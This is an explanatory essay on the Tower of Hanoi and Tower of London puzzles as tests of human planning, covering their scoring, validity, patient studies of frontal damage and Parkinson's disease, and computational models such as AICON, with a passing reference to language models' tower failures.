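# The Tower of Hanoi and Tower of London: what human planning tests teach about AI planning failures

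## What are the tower tasks, and why were they used to measure planning?

The Tower of Hanoi and the Tower of London are puzzles in which a person moves disks or balls between three pegs, one at a time, until they match a target arrangement. Psychologists use both to measure planning, which means working out a sequence of actions and their consequences before or while carrying them out. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas published the Tower of Hanoi in 1883 as a recreational puzzle. Tim Shallice, a British neuropsychologist, described the Tower of London in 1982 as a test for patients with brain damage, and it has become one of the standard tests in neuropsychology. Researchers also use tower puzzles to study how planning develops in children and to test people with schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease or Huntington's disease.

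Clinical testers watch a person move a few pieces between pegs for a few minutes because they want to draw conclusions about how that person organises the rest of their life.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver starts with a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom, and must move the whole stack to another peg. The solver can move only the top disk from a peg and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) recounts the legend Lucas attached to the puzzle, about a tower of 64 golden disks. The puzzle has since become a stock example in programming textbooks.

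The disks on a peg are always stacked from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top, so listing which peg each disk is on fully describes a position. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so n disks have 3^n legal positions. Three disks have 27 and six have 729. *The Tower of Hanoi* (Freiberger, 2012) maps the 27 positions for three disks.

The minimum number of moves for n disks, M(n), is 2^n − 1. The largest disk can move only when nothing lies on top of it and another peg is empty, so all the smaller disks must be on the third peg. Every solution therefore has to move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. This gives M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and since one disk takes one move, the minimums run 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, and so on. The shortest solution is also unique, a fact that *Fibonacci-like sequences for variants of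 the tower of Hanoi* (2022) traces back to Lucas. At one move a second, the shortest solution for the 64 golden disks would take about 585 billion years.

The table gives the seven-move solution for moving three disks from peg A to peg C. Disk 1 is the smallest and disk 3 the largest, and the table lists each stack from bottom to top.

| Move | Disk | From, to | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
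| Start | | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | 1 | A to C | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | A to B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | C to B | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | 3 | A to C | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | B to A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | B to C | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | A to C | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

The key move is the fourth, which takes the largest disk to peg C, and the first three moves clear the way for it. Someone who thinks only about getting disks to peg C will dislike move 3, which takes the smallest disk off C, and may also resist move 5, which returns it to the peg where it began. The solution passes through eight of the 27 possible positions. With ten disks it passes through 1,024 of 59,049, so a solver who strays from the solution can end up in many more positions.

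Psychologists adopted the puzzle partly because so much of the solving is visible. "The game is easy to explain and you can watch people think," the mathematician Andreas Hinz told Freiberger. A tester can draw every position as a dot, join two dots wherever a single legal move connects them, and trace a person's route across the map. The tester can then see where the person left the shortest path and where they paused for a long time.

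The puzzle's regularity also makes it a weaker test of planning. *Fibonacci-like sequences for variants of the tower of Hanoi* gives a rule that solves a tower of any height: the smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction round the pegs, and each turn in between uses the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. (In the table, disk 1 goes to C, then B, then A, then C again.) A person who knows this rule and starts the smallest disk in the right direction can get a perfect score without looking even one move ahead, however tall the tower is.

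### The frontal lobes and the supervisory system

Neuropsychologists count planning among the executive functions, which are mental processes that control other mental processes. Other examples are holding back a habitual response and updating what one is holding in mind. Neuropsychologists have long linked these functions to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. Unterrainer and Owen (2006), in *Planning and problem solving*, trace the link to the physician John Harlow, who argued in 1868 that people with damage there lose their skill in planning. In 1935 the neurosurgeons Wilder Penfield and Joseph Evans described a young woman who had a large part of her frontal lobes removed. She could still cook individual dishes well, but she could not plan and prepare a whole family meal.

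Cases like hers are anecdotes, and Unterrainer and Owen say the same of most of the early evidence. They also warn against equating "frontal" with "planning", because people with mild Parkinson's disease, which affects structures deeper in the brain, can have similar trouble. To get further, researchers needed to work out exactly which abilities the cook had lost and which she had kept.

In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) observed that people mostly carry out practised actions, such as walking along a flat path or brushing an insect off an arm, without attending to them. To explain this, they proposed that memory holds a schema for each well-learned action, a stored routine with its own trigger conditions. A schema's activation depends on how well the situation matches its triggers, whether a larger routine has called it up, the person's motives, and the other active schemas.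 Once activation passes a threshold, the schema controls what the person does. Norman and Shallice called the process by which schemas compete for control contention scheduling, and in their account it needs no deliberate attention.

They placed a supervisory attentional system above contention scheduling. It influences which schemas win the competition by raising or lowering their activation, but it does not carry out actions itself. Norman and Shallice proposed that people need this system when a sequence of actions is new or poorly learned, when an action is dangerous or critical, when they have to suppress a habit, and when a task requires planning. On this account, a driver who means to go to the dentist but finds herself on the road to the office has let contention scheduling run without enough supervision.

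According to the theory, damage to the supervisory system should leave a patient's routine actions more or less intact but impair actions for which the patient has no routine. The woman who could cook every dish but not a whole dinner roughly fits this pattern. Testing the prediction properly required a task that people could not do by habit and a score that the tester could count.

### Why Shallice built a new tower

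Shallice introduced the Tower of London in *Specific impairments of planning* (1982), drawing on ideas from artificial intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first problem-solving programs, had shown how to describe any puzzle as a problem space: a set of states, operators that turn one state into another, a starting state and a goal. They had also described means-ends analysis, a method for finding a route to the goal. The solver picks out the largest difference between the present state and the goal, then looks for an operator that would remove it. If something blocks that operator, removing the obstacle becomes a new subgoal, and the solver applies the same method to it. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, if disks 1 and 2 prevent the solver from moving disk 3 to peg C, clearing them becomes the subgoal.

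With this vocabulary, a researcher can say fairly exactly when a puzzle requires looking ahead. Unterrainer and Owen describe a cruder method, called difference reduction or hill climbing, in which the solver always takes the step that makes the current state look most like the goal. The solver doesn't need to plan when this method works. It fails when the shortest route begins with a step that seems to lead away from the goal, and a test designer can deliberately include such steps.

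The Tower of Hanoi has plenty of backward steps, but according to Unterrainer and Owen, Shallice wanted a test with graded difficulty and a greater variety of qualitatively different problems. In the classic Hanoi task, the tester can change only the number of disks, and each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. In the Tower of London, the tester keeps the same pieces and picks a start and a goal that are two, three, four or five moves apart. Variety also matters for the theory, because a patient who discovers a rule that fits every problem has turned a new task into a routine one, and routine tasks don't require the supervisory system.

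The advantage is a matter of degree, because Hanoi testers can also use irregular starting and finishing positions. Hinz told Freiberger that the puzzle then becomes pretty hard.

Shallice's remaining reason was that earlier planning tests also relied heavily on spatial skill. Patients with frontal damage did badly on mazes and on a task of combining objects to cork a bottle, but a patient might fail these tests solely because of trouble perceiving and picturing things in space. Shallice, working with Rosaleen McCarthy, wanted problems that would depend more on planning and less on spatial ability. How far they succeeded is debatable, because someone solving a Tower of London problem mentally still has to picture where three balls will be several moves later.

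### The Tower of London

The Tower of London has three balls (or beads) of different colours, usually red, green and blue, and three pegs of different heights. The short peg holds one ball, the middle peg two and the tall peg three. The solver moves one ball at a time, always from the top of a peg, to match a goal arrangement shown on a second board or in a picture. The balls are all the same size and any ball may rest on any other, so the heights of the pegs limit the possible moves, as the sizes of the disks do in the Tower of Hanoi.

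The Tower of London has 36 possible positions. *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning* (Brancaccio, de Chiusole and colleagues, 2025) lays them out as a grid of six spatial arrangements by six orders of colour. The tall peg can hold all three balls. It can hold two, with the third on the middle peg or the short one. It can hold one, with the other two both on the middle peg or split between the remaining pegs. Or it can be empty, with two balls on the middle peg and one on the short peg. The three colours can fill each arrangement in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways.

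In a simple problem, a red ball sits at the bottom of the tall peg with a green ball on top of it, and a blue ball is on the middle peg. The goal is to swap red and green, with blue ending on the middle peg. Red and green are already on the correct peg, but each must leave it and return, so the solution takes at least four moves. The solver can move green to the short peg, red to the middle peg on top of blue, green back to the tall peg, and red on top of green. The solver can also finish in four moves by starting with green to the middle peg and red to the short one. A solver who starts by moving blue to the short peg fills a space the other balls need, has to move blue back later, and needs at least six moves in total.

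### What testers score

From one such problem a tester can take several different numbers:

- whether the person solved the problem in the minimum number of moves, which over a whole test gives a count or proportion correct;
- extra moves, meaning moves beyond the minimum (two, for the solver who moved blue first);
- the time between seeing the problem and making the first move, which many researchers report as planning time;
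- the time from the first move to the end, as a total or an average per move;
- rule breaks, such as lifting two balls at once or trying to put a second ball on the short peg.

Cooper and Marsh (2015), in *Set-Shifting as a Component Process of Goal-Directed Problem-Solving*, used all of these except rule breaks, because the computer program they tested 42 adults on accepted only legal moves. They asked people to use as few moves as possible but didn't tell them the minimum, whereas in Shallice's original version the solver knows it. Knowing the minimum changes the task, because a person who finds a five-move solution to a four-move problem has reason to look for a shorter one.

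Other versions give a single overall score. *The role of cognitive flexibility on higher level executive functions*, a study of healthy older adults and people with mild cognitive impairment, used 16 problems and scored each from three down to zero based on the number of attempts, for a total between 0 and 48. Two people can get the same total even if one thinks for a long time and the other starts at once and tries again.

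A study's findings can depend on which score it uses. In *The Tower of London Test*, Anderson, Anderson and Lajoie complained that differences in administration and scoring, together with a lack of norms, had made results hard to interpret, so they set out to standardise the test on 376 children aged seven to thirteen. Older children solved more problems and did so faster, but the number of failed attempts had no clear relation to age. A researcher who had recorded only failed attempts might have concluded that whatever the test measures hardly develops over those years.

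Times are harder to interpret than moves. A long pause before the first move may mean careful planning, but it may also mean confusion, slow perception or a wandering mind. A person who starts quickly may still be planning throughout the task. Brancaccio and colleagues point out that the time after the first move probably includes thinking and correcting errors as well as moving balls.

### From a score to an ability

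Testers call planning a construct, meaning an ability or trait that they can't observe directly but hope to measure with a test. Arithmetic skill is also a construct, which a teacher infers from a student's written answers.

Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of what the test is meant to assess. Suppose a teacher tests arithmetic with long word problems in English, and one pupil reads little English. That pupil's low mark is poor evidence about their arithmetic, even if the teacher scores the test accurately.

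Reliability is how consistent a score is across items, occasions or repeated runs. A bathroom scale that gives the same reading three times in a row is reliable, even if it always reads two kilos too heavy. Consistency alone therefore can't show whether a test measures the right thing.

The London test has a mixed record even on consistency. *Epidemiology of body dysmorphic disorder among adolescents*, a study that used the test, cites two earlier findings. Michalec and colleagues found an internal consistency between 0.33 and 0.60. This coefficient approaches 1 when people who do well on some items also do well on the rest, and testers usually want at least 0.7. Köstering and colleagues gave the test to healthy young adults twice, a week apart, and the two sets of accuracy scores correlated at 0.739. Squaring that correlation shows that scores from one session predict a little over half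 of the variation between people in the other. This may be good enough for comparing groups, but it is weaker support for a conclusion about one patient after one session.

Validity is the harder problem. More than forty years after Shallice's paper, Brancaccio and colleagues still say that basic questions about what the test measures are unsolved. Some researchers think it measures high-level control of thought, others a simpler ability to put steps in order, and others the load on working memory, which keeps information in mind while a person uses it. The test's different scores may not even measure the same construct.

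Failing the puzzle is not enough to show that a person cannot plan. The tester also has to assume that the person would fail again next week, that the failure came from poor planning rather than from forgetting a rule or losing track of a ball, and that planning with coloured balls takes roughly the same ability as planning a family dinner. When Shallice reported that patients with damage at the front of the left hemisphere did badly, he also checked whether poor spatial ability could explain their results.

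In 2025, researchers disagreed about why several language models, the AI systems that produce text in chatbots, failed the Tower of Hanoi once it had enough disks. Some took the failures as a sign that the models could not really reason or plan, while others attributed them to the way the test was set up and scored.

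## Does failing a tower task mean that planning has failed?

Neuropsychologists have had a similar argument about patients ever since Shallice published his first results. He tested 61 people with brain damage and 20 healthy people, according to *A Meta-analysis on the neural basis of planning*, by Nitschke, Köstering and colleagues. He divided the patients into four groups by whether the damage was on the left or right of the brain and towards the front or back. Everyone tried twelve problems of two to five moves. Patients with damage at the left front solved fewer problems than the other three patient groups and took longer to make their first move.

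This fitted the theory of a supervisory system in the frontal lobes. If the test had mainly measured spatial skill, patients with damage further back, in regions that handle spatial perception, should have done worst. Shallice also corrected the scores for spatial skill, estimating how the groups would compare if they were equally good at spatial tests, and the left frontal deficit remained. Such a correction removes only the differences that the spatial tests detect, but it weakened the most obvious rival explanation. Shallice concluded that these patients had a specific impairment of planning.

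Later studies support part of that result. Nitschke and colleagues collected ten Tower of London studies covering 211 patients with frontal damage. No study after Shallice's found a significant difference between left and right frontal damage. But in six of the seven studies that compared frontal patients with healthy people on accuracy, the patients were less accurate, significantly so in four. The exception was a study of children in which the patients were on average two years older than the healthy children. Since older children do better on the test, the age difference may have hidden a deficit.

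So people with frontal damage do tend to fail more tower problems. It is much harder to say what goes wrong when they fail.

### Thinking before and after the first move

One way to find out is to look at when patients stop to think. In 1990 Adrian Owen and colleagues gave a touch-screen version of the Tower of London to 26 patients who had undergone frontal lobe surgery and 26 healthy people of similar age. The patients needed more moves and found fewer perfect solutions. They thought for a normal length of time before the first move, but for much longer than the healthy people after it. A control condition measured how long the movements took, so slow movement does not explain the delay. Patients who had undergone surgery on the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, showed no deficit on the test.

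Owen's group read this as impulsiveness. In their view, the frontal patients start moving before they have found a solution, get into difficulty, and then take a long time to recover. This is a planning deficit in the sense that the patient acts on an unfinished plan. But the underlying problem could be a failure to hold back the first move, and a person who plans well when made to wait could get the same score as someone who can't plan at all.

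Long pauses after the first move may also just mean that someone is planning in stages. To rule this out, Owen, Sahakian and colleagues (1995), in *Dopamine-Dependent Frontostriatal Planning Deficits in Early Parkinson's Disease*, had people solve the problems without moving anything. The screen showed a starting arrangement and a goal, and people worked out the shortest solution in their heads, then touched a number from one to five to say how many moves it needed. The testers told them not to guess and had them try again after a wrong answer until they got it right.

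Healthy people thought about the four- and five-move problems for roughly twice as long as healthy people in an earlier study had thought before their first move in the ordinary version. Owen and colleagues suggested that the slower group had more possible solutions to consider because nobody told them the minimum number of moves. Another possible explanation is that healthy people usually leave part of their planning until after they have started.

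The experiment included 17 patients with frontal surgery and 56 with Parkinson's disease, and each group had an equal number of healthy controls.

| Patients | Number | Accuracy compared with controls | Thinking time on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal lobe surgery | 17 | Worse on four- and five-move problems | No significant difference |
| Mild Parkinson's disease, no medication yet | 22 | Worse on three- and five-move problems | Slower on five-move problems |
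| Mild Parkinson's disease, medicated | 20 | No significant difference | Slower on four- and five-move problems |
| Severe Parkinson's disease, medicated | 14 | Worse on four- and five-move problems | Slower on five-move problems |

Owen and colleagues took the frontal group's results as further evidence of impulsiveness. These patients found the problems harder than the healthy people did yet spent no longer on them before answering, so they seemed to answer before they had a solution.

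The times are weaker evidence for this than they look. They come only from problems that people solved on the first attempt, but haste ought to show on the problems they got wrong. With 17 patients, the study could also easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

The experiment gives at least as much reason to suspect memory. The same people also had to touch four boxes on a screen in as many of the 24 possible orders as they could, while remembering which orders they had already used. Frontal patients produced fewer different orders than their controls, and the fewer they produced, the more attempts they needed on the tower problems. The correlation was −0.79 among the patients and −0.36 among healthy people. Squaring these figures shows that performance on the boxes accounted for about 62% of the variation in tower accuracy among the patients and about 13% among the healthy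 people.

The version in which people count the moves without making them probably strengthens this link. Nothing on the screen changes, so a person has to imagine where the balls have gone and keep a running count. Someone can find the right sequence and still lose count, or find a wrong sequence that happens to have the right length.

Memory and planning are also hard to separate in these patients. In the 1990 study, people with poor tower scores also tended to score poorly on a memory task that involved searching for hidden items. The frontal patients did badly on the memory task partly because they searched in an inefficient order. If disorganised behaviour causes some of their memory failures, then statistically controlling for memory also removes some of the planning differences from the tower scores.

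### The disk that has to come off again

Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman challenged the planning interpretation in *Are the Frontal Lobes Implicated in "Planning" Functions?* (1995). They gave Tower of Hanoi problems to 20 patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, and compared them with healthy people. The patients did worse, but Goel and Grafman concluded that they had trouble with goal-subgoal conflict rather than with looking ahead. This conflict arises when the right move takes a disk away from where it must end up.

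The seven-move solution for three disks has such a conflict at move 3. The largest disk is alone on peg A and the middle disk is on B, and the smallest disk has to leave C, its final peg, to make room for the largest.

There are only three legal moves at this point:

- the smallest disk goes to B, which is correct;
- the smallest disk goes to A, on top of the largest disk, which blocks the disk that needs to move;
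- the middle disk goes back to A, which undoes the previous move.

At move 3, a person who refuses to take the smallest disk off peg C can only undo the previous move. This is the only one of the seven moves that lowers the number of disks on C, which runs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3.

Move 3 requires looking only two moves ahead. It empties peg C so that move 4 can put the largest disk there, where it stays for the rest of the solution. Someone who can see this far and still won't lift the smallest disk has a problem other than short foresight, and this is the sort of patient Goel and Grafman had in mind. But a person who looks only one move ahead will also refuse to lift the disk, because doing so seems to undo progress. Either problem would cause a failure at move 3, so failures there don't show which one a person has.

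A better test compares problems that contain a conflict with similar problems that don't. Robin Morris and colleagues did this in *The effect of goal-subgoal conflict on planning ability* (1997), using a computerised Tower of Hanoi with people who had had surgery on a frontal or a temporal lobe. Patients with left frontal damage had particular difficulty with the conflict problems. That is evidence for Goel and Grafman, since a general loss of foresight should also have shown on problems of similar length without a conflict. (The left-sided result recalls Shallice's, though the Tower of London studies since then give no general support for a difference between the two sides.)

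However, another experiment gives a weak reason to doubt that every frontal patient has trouble with conflicts. In 2001 Pilar Andrés and Martial Van der Linden gave 13 frontal patients and 13 healthy people five-move Tower of London problems that were neutral, facilitating or misleading. If conflict were the main difficulty, the patients should have fallen furthest behind on the misleading problems. Nitschke and colleagues calculated that the patients made slightly fewer moves than the healthy people on all three kinds, and that the difference in their favour was largest on the misleading ones. None of these differences was significant, and 13 patients are too few to rule out a real deficit.

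If many patients fail to make the backward move, the reason may be that seeing the smallest disk on its final peg triggers an urge to leave it there, which they can't suppress. Studies of healthy students give this explanation some support, because the students' Tower of Hanoi scores correlate with their scores on tests of inhibition.

Goel and Grafman later proposed a different explanation with David Pullara, in *A computational model of frontal lobe dysfunction* (2001). They wrote a program that solves Tower of Hanoi problems by finding the largest disk that is out of place and clearing whatever blocks it. The program keeps its goals in a working memory whose contents fade with time. They first adjusted it to match 20 healthy people on problems solved, time taken and number of moves. Then they "lesioned" it by making its working memory fade faster.

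That change made the program forget sooner but did not make its strategy worse. Its scores still fell to resemble those of 20 patients with prefrontal damage, and they fell more on harder problems, as the patients' scores did.

Move 3 shows how forgetting could look like a lack of self-control. The solver takes the smallest disk off C to meet a subgoal, which is to clear the peg for the largest disk. The board doesn't show this subgoal, whereas the final goal usually stays in view as a picture or a second board. A solver who forgets the subgoal sees a disk already in the position shown in the picture and has no reason to move it. To an observer, the solver would seem unable to resist leaving the disk in place, even if their ability to hold back an urge was normal.

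A model that reproduces patients' scores by making memories fade faster shows that this kind of damage would be enough to produce them. Other kinds might be enough too, so the match doesn't prove that patients' memories fade faster. *A Computational Model of Tower of Hanoi Problem Solving* (Varma, 2006) describes a later model, also tested against the behaviour of frontal patients, with a new account of how a solver selects between competing alternatives. That account is closer to the idea of a conflict between moves. Goel, Pullara and Grafman themselves supported the memory explanation only for a narrow range of problems.

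Whether a patient has failed at planning also depends on how planning is defined. A patient who works out the steps and then forgets why the next one matters has failed at planning if it includes keeping the plan in mind while carrying it out, but has failed at something else if planning means only working out the steps. Goel and Grafman's disagreement with the researchers they criticised is partly about this definition, which testing more patients would not settle.

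### Low scores without frontal damage

It is risky to infer frontal lobe damage from a low score, because Parkinson's disease can also lower scores. The disease kills cells that supply the chemical dopamine to the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain. Yet in the experiment by Owen and colleagues, two of the three Parkinson's groups and the frontal surgery group were all less accurate than their controls, so accuracy alone could not have told these patients apart.

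All three Parkinson's groups spent longer thinking than their controls on the hardest problems, but the frontal group didn't. The slowing grew with difficulty, so it was more than a general slowness to respond. The medicated patients with mild symptoms were slow but accurate, which suggests that their planning still worked but took longer. With a strict time limit, many of them would probably have failed the test.

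Medication may also change the score. Patients with mild Parkinson's symptoms who took dopamine-replacing drugs were as accurate as their healthy comparison group, while those who had not yet started treatment were less accurate than theirs. However, Owen and colleagues did not test the same patients before and after treatment. They also point out that Parkinson's lowers dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, so part of the deficit could still originate there.

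The version of the test also affects the result. In a 1992 study with the ordinary Tower of London, Owen's group had found normal planning in unmedicated patients with mild symptoms. The deficit appeared when patients had to solve the whole problem without moving anything. The harder version may have detected a planning problem that the easier one missed, or it may have required more memory than these patients had. The unmedicated patients also did badly on the task with the four boxes, so both explanations remain possible.

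Brain scans of healthy people may help explain why damage in different places could lower the same score. Nitschke and colleagues pooled 31 sets of brain-imaging results for the Tower of London. In the main analysis, which covered 537 people, the task activated the middle part of the upper outer prefrontal cortex on both sides. It also activated areas involved in eye movements and the control of action, parts of the parietal lobes towards the back of the brain, and the caudate (part of the striatum). A scan can't show that a person needs each of these regions to solve the puzzle, but because the task engages so many of them, damage in many places could affect performance.

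Within a single disease, the score can still give some information about where the damage is. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) found a deficit on a four-disk Tower of London in people whose stroke had damaged the frontal lobes, but not in people whose stroke had damaged other areas. A low score might therefore help a clinician who already knows that a patient has had a stroke, but the score alone isn't enough to distinguish a frontal stroke from Parkinson's disease.

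A normal score on a tower task doesn't rule out a planning problem. *Right BA 10 lesions impair performance on real-world planning* (Goel, Gossai and colleagues, 2023) describes patients with prefrontal damage who scored normally on a tower task but planned a trip badly.

Which problems a person fails may be more informative than their total score. McKinlay (2008) reports that Parkinson's patients had no general planning deficit on the Tower of London but had trouble when the order of the subgoals was ambiguous. The order is clear when the goal has all three balls stacked on one peg, because the bottom ball has to be placed first, but a goal with one ball on each peg doesn't show which ball to place first.

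Greater search depth, meaning that the solver has to look further ahead before making any visible progress, did not affect the patients in the same way. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Parkinson's disease simply shortens a person's foresight, because the patients should then have had particular trouble with the deeper problems.

### A model that does not look ahead

*No Plan, Yet Human* (Migacev, Mengers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients could be doing without look-ahead altogether. It used AICON, a system that roboticists had built to control robots that handle objects. At each step, AICON measures the current state of the world, calculates which available action would do most to bring the goal closer, and takes that action, without simulating future positions.

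Removing an obstacle also counts as getting "closer". In the earlier Tower of London problem, green sits on red on the tall peg and the two have to change places. Green has to end up at the bottom, so red must move out of that position, but red can't move until green comes off it. AICON represents links like these mathematically, as estimates of which beads can move and which positions can receive one. It then follows every chain of links to calculate how strongly a small change in each possible action would reduce the distance from the goal, and chooses the action with the strongest effect. The effect weakens as the chain gets longer, so AICON is more likely to go wrong on problems that need a lot of preparation.

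Migacev and colleagues ran AICON on 24 Tower of London problems and compared its results with existing data from four groups: 155 healthy people, 51 with Parkinson's disease, 29 with mild cognitive impairment and 60 who had had a stroke. They tested whether the same problems were hard for the model and for people. For each group, they ranked the problems in two ways, by the share of people who solved them and by the average number of extra moves those people made.

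To compare the rankings they used Kendall's tau, a correlation that depends only on order. It takes every pair of problems and checks whether the model and the people agree on which of the two is harder. Ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / total pairs.

A value of 1 means complete agreement, −1 means complete reversal, and 0 means as many pairs agree as disagree. Twenty-four problems form 276 pairs, so a model that ordered 200 pairs as people do and reversed the other 76 would score about 0.45.

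AICON has two adjustable numbers. One scales how strongly the model changes its estimate of which positions are free, and the other does the same for which beads can move. A model like this can match data simply because it was tuned to them, so the researchers tuned AICON on 22 problems at a time and checked whether it put the remaining two in the right order. They repeated this for 120 randomly chosen pairs out of a possible 276.

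Migacev and colleagues compared AICON with the minimum number of moves and with breadth-first search, a planning method that examines every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. Under this method, a problem counts as harder the more positions the search has to visit. They ran the search from one end of the problem and from both ends at once, and the two-ended version matched people better.

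Two-ended search predicted the order of difficulty for healthy people at least as well as AICON did. AICON predicted it better for all three patient groups, most clearly for the extra moves made by people with Parkinson's disease. Its advantage was statistically significant on both measures for the Parkinson's and stroke groups, but was not significant for the group with mild cognitive impairment, which was the smallest.

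The Parkinson's result deserves some extra weight because it was predicted. Two of AICON's developers had already noticed, while working on a block-stacking puzzle, that the system had trouble with conflicting subgoals and that this resembled what McKinlay and others had reported in Parkinson's patients. Migacev and colleagues set out to check that resemblance, rather than finding it after trying many models on many diseases.

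Much of the agreement, however, comes from comparisons between easy and hard problems, which any of the models can distinguish. When both held-out problems were hard, AICON's predictions became less reliable, and no individual comparison within a difficulty level was significant. The claim about a shift from planning to reacting also requires AICON's advantage to be larger in patients than in healthy people, but the significance tests compare the models within each group and do not directly test that difference. Finally, a match in difficulty does not show that patients choose their moves as AICON does, because two solvers can find the same problems hard while making different wrong moves.

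If the interpretation is right, it changes what a failure at a conflict means. Goel and Grafman saw patients fail at such points and concluded that looking ahead was not the trouble. AICON also does badly when subgoals conflict, and it never looks ahead at all. So a person who had stopped looking ahead, and simply reacted to the board, might produce the very pattern that Goel and Grafman took as evidence against a loss of foresight. (They studied a different puzzle and different patients, so this is a possibility and not a refutation.)

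AICON is also more complex than "no look-ahead" suggests. Its designers gave it the rules of the puzzle and a goal that changes with the state of the board, so that it fills the lowest positions first. Its chains of conditions closely resemble Newell and Simon's means-ends analysis, in which removing an obstacle becomes a subgoal. Many psychologists would call that a form of planning, even though AICON chooses only one move at a time.

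My main doubt about the comparison concerns the planner that AICON beat.

Breadth-first search examines every position at each distance from the start, which few people could do in their heads. Migacev and colleagues cite earlier work in which planners that vary how far they look ahead matched healthy people better than breadth-first search did, but they did not compare such a planner with the patients. A planner that looked only two moves ahead might do poorly on the same problems as AICON, and a patient who solved problems that way would still be planning, just fewer moves ahead.

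## Do people solve the same tower in the same way?

Healthy people also reach the same score in different ways, some of which involve very little planning. In 1975 Herbert Simon worked out several strategies, or procedures for choosing moves, for the Tower of Hanoi. According to McAllister (1985), in *Problem Solving and Beginning Programming*, Simon observed that these strategies "make different demands upon short-term memory". Two people with the same score may therefore have used different abilities.

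### Simon's strategies

Goal recursion starts from the largest disk. *Tower of Hanoi disk-transfer task* (Welsh and Huizinga, 2005) describes a version in which the solver sets the goal of getting the largest disk to its final peg, builds the smaller disks into a tower on the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then repeats the steps for the next largest. Building the smaller tower is itself a Tower of Hanoi problem with one disk fewer, so the solver uses the same method on it. Simon thought that such a solver hardly needs to look at the board, because knowing which goals are unfinished is enough.

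With a perceptual strategy, the solver looks at the board before every move, finds the largest disk that isn't yet on its final peg, and tries to clear whatever blocks it. This solver doesn't have the idea of building a smaller tower on the spare peg. Welsh and Huizinga say the solver therefore often makes an educated guess between two legal moves when placing a small disk.

*Can Self-Explanations and Thinking Aloud Promote Performance at the Tower of Hanoi* (Blech, 2025) describes an experiment in which John Anderson and colleagues taught people the more sophisticated of Simon's perceptual strategies. After two days, the participants could solve five-disk problems of 28 moves almost without error.

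Other solvers notice a pattern in the moves, such as that the smallest disk moves every other turn and visits the pegs in a fixed order. Goldwater's *Cognitive Modeling* also lists rote learning, which means memorising a solution and repeating it, among Simon's strategies.

| Strategy | What the solver must remember | Does it work from an unfamiliar start? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal recursion | Every unfinished goal, in order | Yes, if the solver first checks which disks are already in place |
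| Perceptual | The current goal, since the board shows the rest | Yes |
| Move pattern | The direction of the smallest disk and whether it moves next | Not reliably |
| Rote recall | The whole list of moves and the current place in it | No |

The entry for the perceptual strategy slightly understates how much working memory it can require. The program that Goel, Pullara and Grafman wrote to imitate patients with frontal lobe damage used a perceptual strategy, and Welsh and Huizinga point out that it needed a lot of working memory on long problems.

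An example shows why an unfamiliar start matters. Disk 1 is on peg B, disks 2 and 3 are on peg A, and the goal, as usual, is to stack all three on C. Disk 3 can't move to C until disk 2 is on B, and disk 2 can't move to B until disk 1 has left it. A solver who reasons this way moves disk 1 to C and then follows the ordinary solution, finishing in seven moves.

The move-pattern rule fails from the new start. The usual cycle (A to C to B and back to A) puts disk 1 on A, on top of the other two disks, so no other disk can move. If the solver instead begins by moving disk 2 to C, following the rule returns all three disks to their starting positions after six moves.

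### Seven identical moves

The table below shows how goal recursion and the move-pattern rule solve the three-disk puzzle. From the ordinary starting position, both methods produce the same moves, so nobody could tell from the moves which one a solver was using. Goal recursion keeps its goals in a stack, so the solver finishes the newest goal first and then returns to the one before it.

| Move | Goals in mind, newest last | What the move-pattern rule requires | Move made |
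|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disk 3 to C, disk 2 to B, disk 1 to C | Smallest disk to the next peg in its cycle | Disk 1, A to C |
| 2 | Disk 3 to C, disk 2 to B | The only legal move of another disk | Disk 2, A to B |
| 3 | Disk 3 to C, disk 1 to B | Smallest disk to the next peg | Disk 1, C to B |
| 4 | Disk 3 to C | The only legal move of another disk | Disk 3, A to C |
| 5 | Disk 2 to C, disk 1 to A | Smallest disk to the next peg | Disk 1, B to A |
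| 6 | Disk 2 to C | The only legal move of another disk | Disk 2, B to C |
| 7 | Disk 1 to C | Smallest disk to the next peg | Disk 1, A to C |

Goal recursion and the rule both produce a perfect score, but only goal recursion involves looking ahead. A solver who uses it has three goals in mind before touching a disk in the three-disk puzzle, and would have ten with ten disks. The rule requires no goal for any disk, and it takes no more memory with ten disks than with three.

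*Planning with Brain-inspired AI* goes further. *Planning with Brain-inspired AI* (2020) concludes that the tower puzzles are not proper planning tasks at all, because a solution exists that involves no search. That seems too strong. A person who has never met the rule can't use it, and has to find the moves some other way. The argument also fits the classic Tower of Hanoi much better than the Tower of London, where the start and the goal change from problem to problem. Akira Miyake and colleagues drew the milder conclusion that a person's strategy changes what the Tower of Hanoi measures. (The same difficulty arises with language models that write a program to solve the puzzle instead of listing the moves.)

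Welsh and Huizinga tested how much strategy matters among ordinary students. They analysed results from 81 students who each tried 60 four-disk problems. The students had one attempt at each problem and were told the minimum number of moves. Afterwards, they were shown a 15-move problem and asked how to solve it. They got a point for each element of goal recursion they mentioned: moving the largest disk first, getting the smaller ones out of the way, building a small tower on the spare peg, and repeating the process.

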